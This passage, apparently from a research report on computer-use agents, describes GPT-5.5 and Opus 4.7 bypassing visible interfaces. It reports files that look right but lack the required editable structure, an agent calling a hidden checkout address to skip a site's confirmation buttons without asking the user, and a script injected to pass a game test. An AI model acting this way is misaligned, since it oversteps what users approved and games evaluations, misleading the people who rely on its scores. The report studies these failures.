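GPT-5.5 also tended to produce files that looked right but had the wrong structure. When a tutorial called for an animated slide made of editable objects, it generated a series of finished images. In a video-editing task, it tried to make a video that resembled the example but neglected the editable timeline the task also required. A user who wanted to make a small change to either file would find little to edit.

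Bypassing the screen can also get an agent past a real obstacle in a way its user may not want. GPT-5.5 struggled with the travel site's moving pop-up and some unresponsive buttons, then read the site's code. It found an internal address for opening the checkout page, called it from the logged-in browser, and reached the right hotel and suite, which earned it full marks. The model had understood the booking, and its difficulty was with the screen. But a site's buttons may be there to make a customer confirm a choice, and the agent skipped them without asking.

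In 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of the tasks. These shortcuts make scores harder to interpret. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to play Chrome's built-in dinosaur game, which requires well-timed jumps over obstacles. The model inserted a script that read the game's pixels and pressed the keys, and it reached a passing score. The researchers recorded the model's ability to react to a moving screen as untested.
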